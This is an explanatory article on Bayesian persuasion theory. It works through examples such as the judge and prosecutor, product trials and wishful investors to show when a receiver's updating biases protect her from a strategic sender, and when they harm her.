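# When a receiver's biases protect against a strategic persuader

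## The persuasion problem and what counts as being better off

In economic theory, persuasion means changing what people do by changing what they believe, without paying or threatening them. A sender who wants a particular action designs or supplies information, and a receiver gets the information and chooses the action. Examples include a drug company and a regulator, a car dealer and a customer, or a lobbyist and a politician. The receiver usually knows what the sender wants. The standard models also assume that she revises her beliefs without error, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

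Real people often depart from that rule. Some mistakes make a receiver easier to manipulate, but others make her harder to persuade, so the sender may have to tell her more. Whether she ends up better off depends on the kind of mistake, what the sender knows about it, and what we compare her with.

### The judge and the prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model from which most of this work starts, and illustrates it with a courtroom example. A defendant is either guilty or innocent. The judge and the prosecutor share a prior, or initial belief, that the chance of guilt is 30%. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and convicts by assumption.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not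 the defendant is guilty.

The prosecutor can influence the judge only by designing the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. The model represents these choices by the probability of each possible finding if the defendant is guilty and its probability if the defendant is innocent. The judge sees both the design and the finding, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the finding in full.

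That obligation gives the prosecutor commitment, meaning that before he learns the facts, he makes a binding announcement of how his messages will depend on them. Without it he would be tempted to report damning evidence every time, and the judge would have no reason to listen. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is more realistic than it looks. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Schools also commit themselves when they adopt a coarse grading scale, as do soft-drink makers when they run a public taste test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so the model gives an upper bound on what a sender who cannot commit can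 gain from persuasion.

### The best investigation

The prosecutor can shape the judge's beliefs in many ways, but Bayes' rule imposes one constraint. Call her belief after a message s her posterior. By definition it equals the probability that the defendant is guilty and the message is s, divided by the probability of s. Multiply each posterior by the probability of its message, add up over all the messages, and the denominators cancel:

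Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = Σ P(guilty and s) = P(guilty) = 0.3

So her posteriors must average to her prior. An investigation that sometimes raises her suspicion must at other times lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. They also prove the converse, that every Bayes-plausible set of posteriors results from some investigation. The prosecutor can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of designing an investigation. He wants to put as much probability as possible on posteriors of 0.5 or higher while keeping the average at 0.3.

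Let p be the probability of conviction. The judge's posterior is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits, so her average posterior is at least 0.5p. Since that average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches 0.6 only if the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and exactly 0 when she acquits. The best policy therefore produces a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which gives the required average of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

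The prosecutor can win convictions with an investigation that has two possible findings, one incriminating and one exonerating. If the defendant is guilty, the finding is always incriminating. If the defendant is innocent, it is exonerating with probability 4/7 and incriminating with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

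A graph gives the same answer, and the method extends to many kinds of biased receiver. Plotted against the judge's belief μ, the prosecutor's payoff is a step, 0 below μ = 0.5 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that never dips below this step rises along the line 2μ until μ = 0.5 and then stays flat at 1. Its height at the prior, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, is the most the prosecutor can get. Persuasion helps the prosecutor exactly when this curve lies above the original graph at the prior.

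### What the judge gets out of it

| What the judge learns | Convictions per 100 defendants | Right verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Everything | 30 | 100 |
| What the prosecutor's best investigation shows | 60 | 70 |

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. Under the prosecutor's policy, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70. She is no better off, even though she now knows for certain that those 40 are innocent.

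Information helps a decision-maker only when it leads her to an action she strictly prefers to the one she would have taken anyway. After the exonerating finding, she acquits, as she would have done without it. The incriminating finding changes her action but leaves her indifferent between the two verdicts, so she would lose nothing by acquitting. This indifference results from the prosecutor's strategy. If she strictly preferred to convict after the incriminating finding, he could arrange for a few more innocent defendants to receive it and she would still convict. He keeps adding innocent defendants until she no longer gains from the finding.

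Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result when a firm chooses what kind of trial to offer a consumer who would not buy by default. The firm's best trial leaves consumers either sure that the product is not for them or just positive enough to buy, and the firm takes all the consumer surplus.

The receiver's gain is zero only when she has two actions and the sender wants the same one whatever the facts. In another of their examples, a politician picks a policy anywhere on a scale, and a lobbyist's favorite policy depends partly on what is best for society. If that dependence is strong enough, the lobbyist does best by commissioning a fully revealing study, and the politician gains a great deal. Even in the courtroom example, the judge would gain if she could collect a little evidence of her own after an incriminating finding.

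### Conservatism, stubbornness and skepticism

Once the receiver makes mistakes, her belief after a message and the belief that Bayes' rule would give are two different things. The second is the true posterior. Conservatism means moving from the prior toward the true posterior but stopping short. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, write it as a weighted average:

belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × true posterior

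The weight χ runs from 0, where the judge follows Bayes' rule, to 1, where she never changes her mind. If a judge with χ = 0.25 faces the investigation that was best against a rational judge, the true posterior after the incriminating finding is 0.5, but she believes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.45 and acquits. The policy that produced 60 convictions now produces none, so the prosecutor has to use a different one, and any gain from conservatism has to come from that change.

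Psychologists had evidence of conservatism by the 1960s. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments in which people usually revised their probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, and Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, cited many such findings. A single constant χ simplifies that evidence, since the bias in the 1966 experiments shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews situations in which people update too much as well as too little.

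Stubbornness is conservatism so strong that no single message changes the receiver's action. Even conclusive proof of guilt raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.3χ + (1 − χ), or 1 − 0.7χ, which is below 0.5 once χ exceeds 5/7, about 0.71. De Clippel and Zhang reserve "stubborn" for a receiver who never updates, but a judge who chooses between two verdicts after one message gives the same verdict at χ = 0.75 as at χ = 1.

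Skepticism means reading a message, or a silence, as less favorable to the sender's case than it appears. A skeptical judge discounts only what helps the prosecutor, whereas a conservative judge also discounts good news for the defendant (with χ = 0.25, she still gives a 7.5% chance of guilt to someone whom the investigation has cleared). Easley and Ghosh (2016), in *Playing Dumb Can be Smart*, study a skeptical buyer, whom they call pessimistic. She reacts too little to good signals about a seller and too much to bad ones. A judge is skeptical of silence if she hears nothing about a laboratory test and concludes that the result must have favored the defense. This inference is sometimes correct, and becomes a bias when it goes further than the evidence warrants.

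### Better off than what?

The claim that a bias helps the receiver can mean several things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Whether a biased receiver does worse than a rational one in the same position depends on whether the sender can respond to the bias. If the source of information is fixed, as when an experimenter draws balls from an urn, a receiver who applies Bayes' rule and then makes the best choice gets the highest possible payoff, so a bias is at best harmless. Easley and Ghosh stress that this argument fails when a strategic seller sets the quality of the goods or signals with the buyer's habits in mind. A bias still makes the receiver's choices worse given what the sender offers, but it also changes what the sender offers. A fair comparison therefore lets the prosecutor design one investigation for the rational judge and another for the biased one.

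Another benchmark is how well the receiver would do with no advice. A rational receiver never does worse than this, because she can always ignore what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality is probably at work. A biased receiver can do worse than she would without advice. De Clippel and Zhang mention the totally gullible receiver, who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests. A judge like that convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, when she would have been right about 70 without advice. The rational judge is also right about 70, so the two benchmarks are easy to confuse in the courtroom example. They differ in the example of the well-aligned lobbyist, where a politician who never updates does exactly as well as one without advice, but much worse than a rational one, who learns everything.

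A worse outcome for the sender doesn't necessarily mean the receiver is better off. A stubborn judge denies the prosecutor every conviction but still gets only 70 verdicts right.

A receiver's average payoff can be computed with her own probabilities, which gives her perceived payoff, or with the true ones, which gives her actual payoff. If the prosecutor always tells the gullible judge that guilt is certain, she thinks every verdict is right, so her perceived payoff is 1, but her actual payoff is 0.3. The perceived payoff can also be lower than the actual one. With a fully revealing investigation, the judge with χ = 0.25 gets every verdict right, but she is only 82.5% sure of her convictions and 92.5% sure of her acquittals, so her perceived payoff is 0.895. De Clippel and Zhang evaluate a biased consumer by her actual payoff. Easley and Ghosh compute their buyer's payoff from her own distorted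 posteriors, though they weight these by the correct frequency of each signal. Gains reported in the two papers are therefore different quantities. Because a person can feel well served while being exploited, whether a bias protects her should be judged by her actual payoff.

The economist Joel Sobel raised the possibility of harmless biases soon after the judge example appeared, in his book chapter *Giving and Receiving Advice* (2013). He expected evidence on behavioral biases to reveal new ways for opportunistic senders to escape the rule that posteriors average to the prior, and so to take advantage of biased receivers. But he added that a bias need not leave the receiver worse off, and suggested that someone work out when it does not. He reasoned that harmless biases would presumably survive the evolutionary arguments that are supposed to eliminate bad decision rules. Easley and Ghosh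 are more careful, declining to claim that the payoff from a bias explains why people have it. Later theorists took up Sobel's narrower question of when a bias does not hurt a receiver facing a sender who wants to exploit it, and some also asked whether the bias could help.

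## Theory: why a conservative or pessimistic receiver is told more

A conservative judge acquits after the investigation that works best against a rational judge, so a prosecutor who knows about her bias has to design a different one. The prosecutor can find it by repeating the earlier calculation with one number changed.

### The judge needs stronger evidence

Suppose a finding produces a true posterior of ν. The judge leaves weight χ on her prior of 0.3, so she believes 0.3χ + (1 − χ)ν, and she convicts if that is at least 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 from both sides gives (1 − χ)(ν − 0.3) ≥ 0.2, or

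ν ≥ 0.3 + 0.2/(1 − χ)

Here t denotes the right-hand side. Her belief has to rise by 0.2 before she convicts, but she moves only a fraction 1 − χ of the way that the evidence warrants, so the evidence has to justify a rise of 0.2/(1 − χ). *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any receiver with two actions and two possible facts as the prior plus d/(1 − χ), where d is the distance from her prior to the belief at which she acts.

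The prosecutor then reasons as in the rational case, with t in place of 0.5. His best investigation produces a true posterior of t when the judge convicts and 0 when she acquits, so she convicts with probability 0.3/t.

Only innocent defendants get the exonerating finding, so every acquittal is right, and acquittals make up 1 − 0.3/t of all cases. A conviction is right with probability t, so correct convictions make up 0.3/t × t = 0.3 of all cases, which is every guilty defendant. Adding the two gives the judge's accuracy:

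accuracy = 1.3 − 0.3/t

| χ | True posterior needed to convict (t) | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 54.5 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| above 5/7 | unattainable | 0 | 0 | 70 |

At χ = 0.5, for example, t is 0.3 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.7. The prosecutor still incriminates all 30 guilty defendants, but he can add only about 13 innocent ones, because any more would push the share of guilty people in the incriminated group below 70%. Against the rational judge he could add 30. The judge's whole gain comes from the about 17 innocent defendants whom the prosecutor can no longer incriminate.

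Her poor reasoning does her no harm here. A judge with χ = 0.5 goes wrong when the true posterior lies between 0.5 and 0.7, where she acquits although she should convict. The prosecutor's best investigation produces no findings in that range, since they wouldn't get him a conviction. She therefore gives the same verdict as a rational judge after every finding she sees.

She also can't tell that she has gained. After an incriminating finding she is indifferent between the two verdicts, as the rational judge was, so she thinks she would do as well by acquitting everyone. Her perceived payoff is therefore 0.7 for every χ up to 5/7, which means she believes 70% of her verdicts are right, even at χ = 5/7, where all of them are.

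### Where the protection gives out

Accuracy rises faster as χ approaches 5/7. Going from 0 to 0.2 adds about 5 points, while going from 0.5 to 5/7, a similar distance, adds about 13. At χ = 5/7 only conclusive proof will persuade the judge, so the prosecutor has to reveal everything. Above 5/7 the judge is stubborn, so she acquits everyone and her accuracy falls back to 70%. A small increase in conservatism can therefore remove the entire benefit, since she is right 99.7% of the time at χ = 0.71 but only 70% of the time at χ = 0.72.

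In this example, overshooting still leaves her no worse off than a rational judge, but only because the rational judge gains nothing from the investigation. The limit also applies only to a single message. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that a sender who releases information in stages can sometimes gain more from a conservative receiver than he could with any single message.

### A stricter standard of proof

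The conservative judge behaves like a rational judge with a stricter standard of proof. De Clippel and Zhang prove more generally that if a receiver's belief is a fixed weighted average of the true posterior and some other belief, the sender's best message is the one he would send to a rational receiver with suitably altered payoffs. For χ = 0.5, the equivalent rational judge thinks it 7/3 times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one, and so also needs a true posterior of at least 0.7 to convict.

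The real judge considers the two errors equally bad, and her accuracy in the table weights them equally. She benefits because the prosecutor has to meet a stricter standard than her own interests require. A rational judge with a standard of 0.5 can't get him to run the same investigation, because he knows she will convict on weaker evidence.

An unbiased judge may also benefit if the prosecutor worries that she might be biased. De Clippel and Zhang also consider a prosecutor who expects the judge to reason more or less correctly but fears that her belief may miss the true posterior by up to ε. If he wants an investigation that works whatever mistake she makes within that range, he has to aim for a true posterior of 0.5 + ε. With ε = 0.05 he aims for 0.55, as he would against a judge known to have χ = 0.2. If she is in fact perfectly rational, she still gets about 75 verdicts right instead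 of 70.

### A consumer with a bias against the product

The courtroom example has only two possible facts, and stronger evidence is better for the judge as long as it is attainable. De Clippel and Zhang's second example, in which the facts vary by degree, adds a bias to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a firm that chooses what kind of product trial to offer a consumer.

Quality in this example means how well the product suits this particular consumer, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Her payoff is the quality if she buys and the value of her outside option, u, if she doesn't. Average quality is below u, so she won't buy without information. The firm cares only about making the sale.

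After a message, her belief is a weighted average of the true posterior and a fixed belief under which expected quality is m. Here χ stands for the weight on that fixed belief. If the fixed belief is her prior, she is simply conservative. If it is gloomier than her prior, she is pessimistic as well. Write q for the true expected quality after a message. She buys if χm + (1 − χ)q ≥ u, that is, if

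q ≥ (u − χm)/(1 − χ)

The firm wants to recommend the product as often as it can while keeping average quality, when it recommends buying, at the level on the right. Recommending the best matches raises that average the most, which lets the firm recommend more mediocre ones too. The firm therefore recommends the product whenever quality exceeds a cutoff and reveals nothing else. It sets the cutoff as low as it can while keeping the average quality above it high enough to persuade her.

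If the consumer is rational, that average must equal u. The cutoff must then lie below u, so the firm is mixing products she should not buy with ones she should. De Clippel and Zhang describe her as consuming too much. A bias with m below u raises the average the firm must offer, and the firm can reach that higher average only by raising the cutoff.

She would do best if the cutoff were exactly u, since she would then buy precisely the products that beat her outside option. Let A be the average quality of all products better than u. The firm sets the cutoff at u when an average of A is just enough to persuade her, so χm + (1 − χ)A = u. Solving for χ gives the ideal amount of bias:

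χ = (A − u)/(A − m)

Suppose every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the outside option is worth 0.6, and the pessimistic pull is toward 0.3. The average quality above a cutoff c is (1 + c)/2. For a rational consumer this has to equal 0.6, so c = 0.2. She buys 80% of the time, gets an average of 0.6 when she does, and ends up with 0.6 overall, the same as without the firm.

The average quality of products better than 0.6 is 0.8, so the ideal bias is χ = (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. With this bias, the consumer buys 40% of the time, and the products she buys have an average quality of 0.8. Her actual payoff is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, the most she could get even with complete information about quality.

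| χ | Average quality needed for a sale | Firm's cutoff | Chance that she buys | Her actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.66 |
| above 4/7 (about 0.57) | over 1 | none | 0% | 0.60 |

Once χ passes 0.4, the consumer is so hard to persuade that she misses products she would have been glad to have. At χ = 0.5, for example, the firm recommends only products better than 0.8, so she misses those between 0.6 and 0.8. When χ is greater than (1 − u)/(1 − m) = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, the required average exceeds 1 and no sale is possible.

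Her payoff therefore falls back to 0.60 gradually, whereas the judge's accuracy fell all at once. The difference comes from what the sender gives up to make his evidence stronger. The prosecutor only gives up convictions of innocent defendants, whom the judge wants cleared. The firm gives up bad matches first and then has to give up good ones too.

The information also changes differently in the two cases. A rational observer of the courtroom would learn strictly more from the investigation aimed at the conservative judge. An observer of the firm would learn something different, but not strictly more. A message that quality exceeds 0.6 is better news than a message that it exceeds 0.2, but the consumer with χ = 0.4 can no longer tell a product worth 0.1 from one worth 0.5. She gains because the firm now sets its cutoff at the quality where her own decision changes.

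Ordinary conservatism would protect her as well. With a pull toward the prior mean of 0.5, the ideal χ is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the firm can't make a sale if χ is above 0.8. Even a pull toward 0.55, which is more optimistic than her prior, makes the firm raise its cutoff. The bias protects her because a consumer who held the fixed belief m wouldn't buy, but if m were above 0.6, the bias would help the firm.

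De Clippel and Zhang offer this example in answer to Sobel's question about when biases are harmless, and it shows that a bias can even help the consumer. But the benefit depends on a good deal of luck, because her χ has to suit her outside option and the spread of quality, and nothing in the model moves it toward the ideal value. The model also lets the firm influence her only through information, while a real firm might respond to such a bias with a discount.

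### What the sender would prefer

In both examples the sender loses as the receiver's bias grows. Convictions fall from 60 to 30 and then to none, and the chance of a sale falls from 80% to zero. De Clippel and Zhang prove that this holds generally for conservatism. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action, whatever the facts, never does worse with a less conservative receiver.

The proof compares the beliefs that a sender can create. Conclusive evidence moves a judge with χ = 0.5 down to a belief of 0.15 or up to 0.65, so the prosecutor can produce only beliefs in that range. With χ = 0.2, the range runs from 0.06 to 0.86. In both cases the judge's beliefs must average to 0.3. The prosecutor can therefore use weaker evidence to produce in the less conservative judge any set of beliefs that he can produce in the more conservative one. Since the judge acts on her belief and the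 prosecutor cares only about her act, he can do at least as well against the judge with χ = 0.2.

This argument fails when the sender also cares about the facts, because the same receiver belief then corresponds to different facts at different values of χ. De Clippel and Zhang illustrate this with a manager considering a new venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that either Abe or Bob could run. Bob would amplify both the gains and the losses, so the manager prefers him once she is more than 80% confident of success. Abe gathers the information. If she picks him, he gains 1 from success and loses 2 from failure; otherwise he gets nothing. His interests match hers when he gets the job, so he would like to tell her the truth, but she will choose Bob if the news is too good.

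With a rational manager, Abe does best with good news that raises her belief to exactly 80%. He can deliver it with probability 5/8, for an expected payoff of 5/8 × (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.25. If she has χ = 0.1, he can let the true posterior after good news rise to 5/6, because she will believe 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.8. That news comes with probability 3/5 and gives him 3/5 × (5/6 − 2 × 1/6) = 0.3. The manager picks Abe in both cases, so her conservatism lets him be more candid without losing the job, and she gains too because her payoff from picking him rises with his.

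De Clippel and Zhang also prove that updating rules can't be ranked in general by how well they serve the sender if the sender can have any goals. For any two different rules in a broad class that includes Bayes' rule and conservatism, some sender would strictly prefer that the receiver use the first, and another would strictly prefer the second.

### Why advice can't hurt a conservative receiver

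The judge and the consumer gain because the sender knows their bias and adjusts to it. A sender might instead misjudge the bias, or want to do harm. Pan and colleagues prove that even then, no signal can bring a conservative receiver's average actual payoff below what she would get with no advice, although she chooses her actions using the wrong probabilities.

The proof rests on the fact that an expected payoff is a weighted average, and so changes along a straight line as the probabilities move from one belief toward another. Suppose that a message leads the receiver to drop her default action, the one she would take without advice, for a new one. Consider how much better the new action is than the default at three different beliefs:

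- At her prior the difference is zero or negative, because the default was her best choice there.
- At the belief she holds after the message it is zero or positive, because she switched.
- The true posterior lies further along the same line, since she stopped short of it. The difference must be at least as large there as at her own belief.

If the judge has χ = 0.5 and a finding makes guilt 80% likely, her belief moves from 0.3 to 0.55, and she convicts. The advantage of convicting over acquitting is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of guilt. This is −0.4 at her prior, 0.1 at her updated belief and 0.6 at the true posterior. Convicting is therefore the right decision, though she underestimates its advantage.

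So whenever a conservative receiver changes her action, she does at least as well as she would have by keeping the default, and when she doesn't change it, she gets the default payoff. Because true posteriors average to the prior, always taking the default would give her, on average across messages, exactly the payoff she would get without advice. Pan and colleagues make the same argument algebraically, writing the true posterior as (belief − χ × prior)/(1 − χ) and comparing the chosen action with the default.

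The result predates their paper. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that some information is never worse than none under a wide range of rules by which people underreact to it. He explains that in the simple two-action case, the worst outcome for such a person is a false negative, in which she keeps to the status quo when she should have abandoned it.

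The guarantee depends on her belief lying between her prior and the true posterior. If she overreacts, her belief goes past the true posterior, and the straight line no longer protects her. The proof also doesn't cover every pessimist. Suppose a consumer has χ = 0.4 and a pull toward 0.3, but a prior mean of 0.7, so she would buy by default. An uninformative message lowers her estimate to 0.54, and she turns down a product she should have bought.

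### More information than she can use

Even when some information is guaranteed to be no worse than none, more isn't necessarily better than less. Whitmeyer gives an example with two equally likely facts, one good and one bad. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields 20 if the fact is good and −30 if it is bad, so the risky action is worth taking when the good fact is at least 60% likely. The receiver has χ = 0.5.

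Suppose first that she gets either bad news, which rules out the good fact, or good news, which makes it 75% likely. Good news comes two-thirds of the time and raises her belief to 62.5%, so she takes the risk, which is then worth 7.5 on average. Her overall payoff is 5.

Suppose the good news instead comes in two equally common kinds, one that makes the good fact 62.5% likely and one that makes it 87.5% likely. This source is strictly more informative, but the weaker good news raises her belief only to about 56%, so she plays safe when she should take the risk. Her payoff falls to about 4.58. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the true posterior in the same way whatever its source, only Bayes' rule ensures both that more information never hurts and that it always helps in some decision.

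The judge avoids this trap because the prosecutor wants a conviction. Mildly incriminating news that is too weak to change her verdict is no use to him, so he combines it with stronger evidence until she is willing to convict. An impartial source that passed on everything it found would have no reason to combine the evidence this way.

A sender's knowledge of the bias can also work against the receiver when she has more than two actions. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a fact has a prior probability of 10%. The receiver can do nothing, take a cautious action that is worthwhile if the probability is at least 20%, or take a bold action that is worthwhile if it is at least 50%. The sender's payoffs from these choices are 0, 2 and 10 respectively. A sender who assumes she is rational aims for the bold action, and sends good news with a true posterior of 50% one time in five.

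If she has χ = 0.8, that news raises her belief only to 18%, so she does nothing and gets 0. A sender who knows her bias realizes that he can't persuade her to take the bold action, since even conclusive proof would raise her belief only to 28%. He aims for the cautious action instead, which requires a true posterior of 60%, and she gets about 0.33, more than she gets when the sender doesn't know her bias.

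With χ = 2/3 the comparison reverses. The mistaken sender's news raises the receiver's belief to about 23%, and she takes the cautious action, for an average payoff of 0.3. The informed sender knows that a true posterior of 40% is enough for the cautious action, so he sends weaker good news more often, and she gets 0.25. A rational receiver facing the same sender would get 0.3, so here a known bias leaves her worse off than no bias. Conservatism still raises the evidence needed for each action, but the sender can no longer persuade her to take the bold action. He aims for the cautious one instead, which takes less evidence than he would have shown a rational receiver.

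## Theory: when the same biases stop helping or do harm

The judge and the consumer gain because their bias pulls them toward what they would have done without advice, so the sender needs better evidence to persuade them. A bias toward the action the sender wants has the opposite effect, and can leave the receiver worse off than a rational receiver, or even than if she had heard nothing.

### A bias in favor of the product

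The consumer in the earlier example has an outside option worth 0.6, and every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she likes the brand, her belief is pulled toward an expected quality of 0.8 instead of 0.3. The average quality she needs before she buys is then (0.6 − 0.8χ)/(1 − χ), which falls as χ rises.

| χ | Average quality needed for a sale | Firm's cutoff | Chance that she buys | Her actual payoff |
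|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.555 |
| 1/3 or more | 0.50 or less | none | 100% | 0.50 |

Once χ reaches 1/3, the firm no longer needs any evidence to make a sale. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a receiver like this can treat an uninformative message as good news. If the firm stays silent, she expects a quality of 0.5 and doesn't buy. An empty advertisement raises her estimate to 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6, so she buys whatever the quality. Her expected payoff is then 0.5, compared with 0.6 without the firm.

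### When persuasion leaves the receiver worse off

In the published version of their paper (2022), De Clippel and Zhang examine when persuasion harms the receiver. In the simplest case, she has two actions and the sender only wants her to switch from her default. As in the examples, the sender gives her the weakest evidence that will make her switch, so persuasion harms her exactly when that evidence is too weak to justify switching.

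A conservative receiver never switches in response to evidence that weak, so Pan and colleagues could prove that advice never hurts her on average. The brand-loyal consumer lacks this protection because her belief can move further than the evidence warrants.

Overreaction does the same damage to the judge. De Clippel and Zhang describe a two-parameter formula that Grether proposed in 1980 as the most common model of non-Bayesian updating. With two possible facts it amounts to

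believed odds of guilt = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. When α is below 1, the judge gives too little weight to how common guilt is, which is called base-rate neglect. When β is above 1, she gives too much weight to the finding.

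The prior odds of guilt are 3/7, so a rational judge convicts if the likelihood ratio is at least 7/3, or about 2.33. A judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 convicts if the ratio is at least about 1.53. The prosecutor can then incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and about 46 innocent ones, and the judge convicts them all even though an incriminated defendant is only 40% likely to be guilty. The judge gets 54 of 100 verdicts right, compared with 70 if there were no investigation. A judge with α = 1 and β = 2 has the same threshold and does equally badly.

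The opposite errors protect her. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, she needs a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 and gets 87 verdicts right, the same as the conservative judge with χ = 0.5. But this kind of underreaction never turns into stubbornness, because conclusive evidence has an infinite likelihood ratio and so convinces her at any β above zero. Her accuracy climbs toward 100% as β falls toward zero. The sudden collapse at χ = 5/7 thus comes from the weighted-average formula, and other kinds of underreaction need not produce it.

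### Misjudging how much the adviser disagrees

A receiver can update correctly and still go wrong because she misunderstands the situation. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) study a company that wants to continue a project only if it is profitable. The company hires a consultant who wants the project to continue only if it is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision suits them and 0 otherwise, and the consultant commits to an investigation in advance. The company knows the project has a 40% chance of being profitable and a 65% chance of being sustainable, but wrongly treats the two as independent.

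| Project | What the company assumes | True probability in Senkov and Kerman's example | True probability with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Sustainable but loss-making | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Unsustainable but profitable | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The two sides agree about the projects in the first two rows. In Senkov and Kerman's example, these projects have a total probability of 55%, but the company believes it is 47%.

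The consultant wants to recommend every sustainable project. The company will follow a recommendation only if it thinks a recommended project is at least 50% likely to be profitable, so he also has to recommend some unsustainable but profitable projects. If the company knew the true probabilities, he would have to recommend only half of those. But the naive company overestimates how many sustainable projects lose money, so he has to recommend 93% of the unsustainable but profitable ones. The company's actual payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.643, and the consultant's falls from 0.95 to 0.907. Its gain equals his loss because whenever they disagree about a project, exactly one of them gets the decision they want.

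The last column shows the opposite case, where the company overestimates how often the two sides agree. By Senkov and Kerman's formula, the consultant now recommends all the projects that are both sustainable and profitable, two-thirds of the sustainable loss-making ones, and no others. The company thinks a recommended project is 50% likely to be profitable, but the true figure is 43%. The company's payoff is 0.533, less than the 0.6 it would get by canceling the project without advice.

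Senkov and Kerman prove that, in general, the company's mistake can help only if it makes agreement with the consultant seem less likely than it is, and can hurt only if it makes agreement seem more likely. The company makes the same assumption in both cases, and whether the assumption protects it depends on a correlation it knows nothing about.

### Wishful thinking

The direction of some biases depends on the decision. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a receiver who enjoys looking forward to good outcomes. She adopts the belief that maximizes her expected payoff under that belief minus a psychological penalty for self-deception. The penalty is 1/ρ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and the true posterior, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The larger ρ is, the more wishful she is.

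Her resulting belief in each outcome is its true probability times e^(ρ × payoff), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The payoff is the one from the action she means to take. Good outcomes gain weight, especially when the action is risky. If the action pays the same in every outcome, she has no reason to hope for one over another, so her belief equals the true posterior.

Suppose an asset gains 1 with probability 30% and otherwise loses 1, and that ρ = 0.5. A rational investor buys when the probability of a gain is at least 50%. A wishful investor buys when it is at least 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, because she then believes it is at least 62%. Out of 100 cases, a broker who wants to sell can recommend the asset to her in all 30 where it gains and in about 49 where it loses. The wishful investor loses about 0.19 on average, whereas a rational investor would break even. Augias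 and Barreto prove for a more general asset that a broker selling a risky product is always more effective with a wishful investor than with a rational one.

The same person is harder to persuade when the sender recommends caution. Suppose an illness has a 30% chance of being severe, which would mean a loss of 2 for her, while preventive treatment means a loss of 1. Going without treatment is now the gamble, and she accepts treatment only if severe illness is at least 62% likely. A health agency that wanted as many people treated as possible could persuade 48 out of 100 people like her, compared with 60 out of 100 rational people. Augias and Barreto offer this as an explanation for why information campaigns often fail to increase spending on preventive care.

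By the same calculation as in the judge example, though, wishful thinking protects the patient here. Because the agency needs stronger evidence to persuade people, 82 out of 100 make the right decision instead of 70. But this assumes the agency would exaggerate the danger if it could, and a real health agency may just want people to be well.

### Honest advisers

If the sender wants what the receiver wants, he already tells her everything useful, so demanding stronger evidence gains her nothing and can make her ignore good advice. De Clippel and Zhang mention a doctor who wants what is best for his patient but knows that she underreacts to bad news. He can still convince her with a conclusive test unless she is stubborn, but most tests aren't conclusive.

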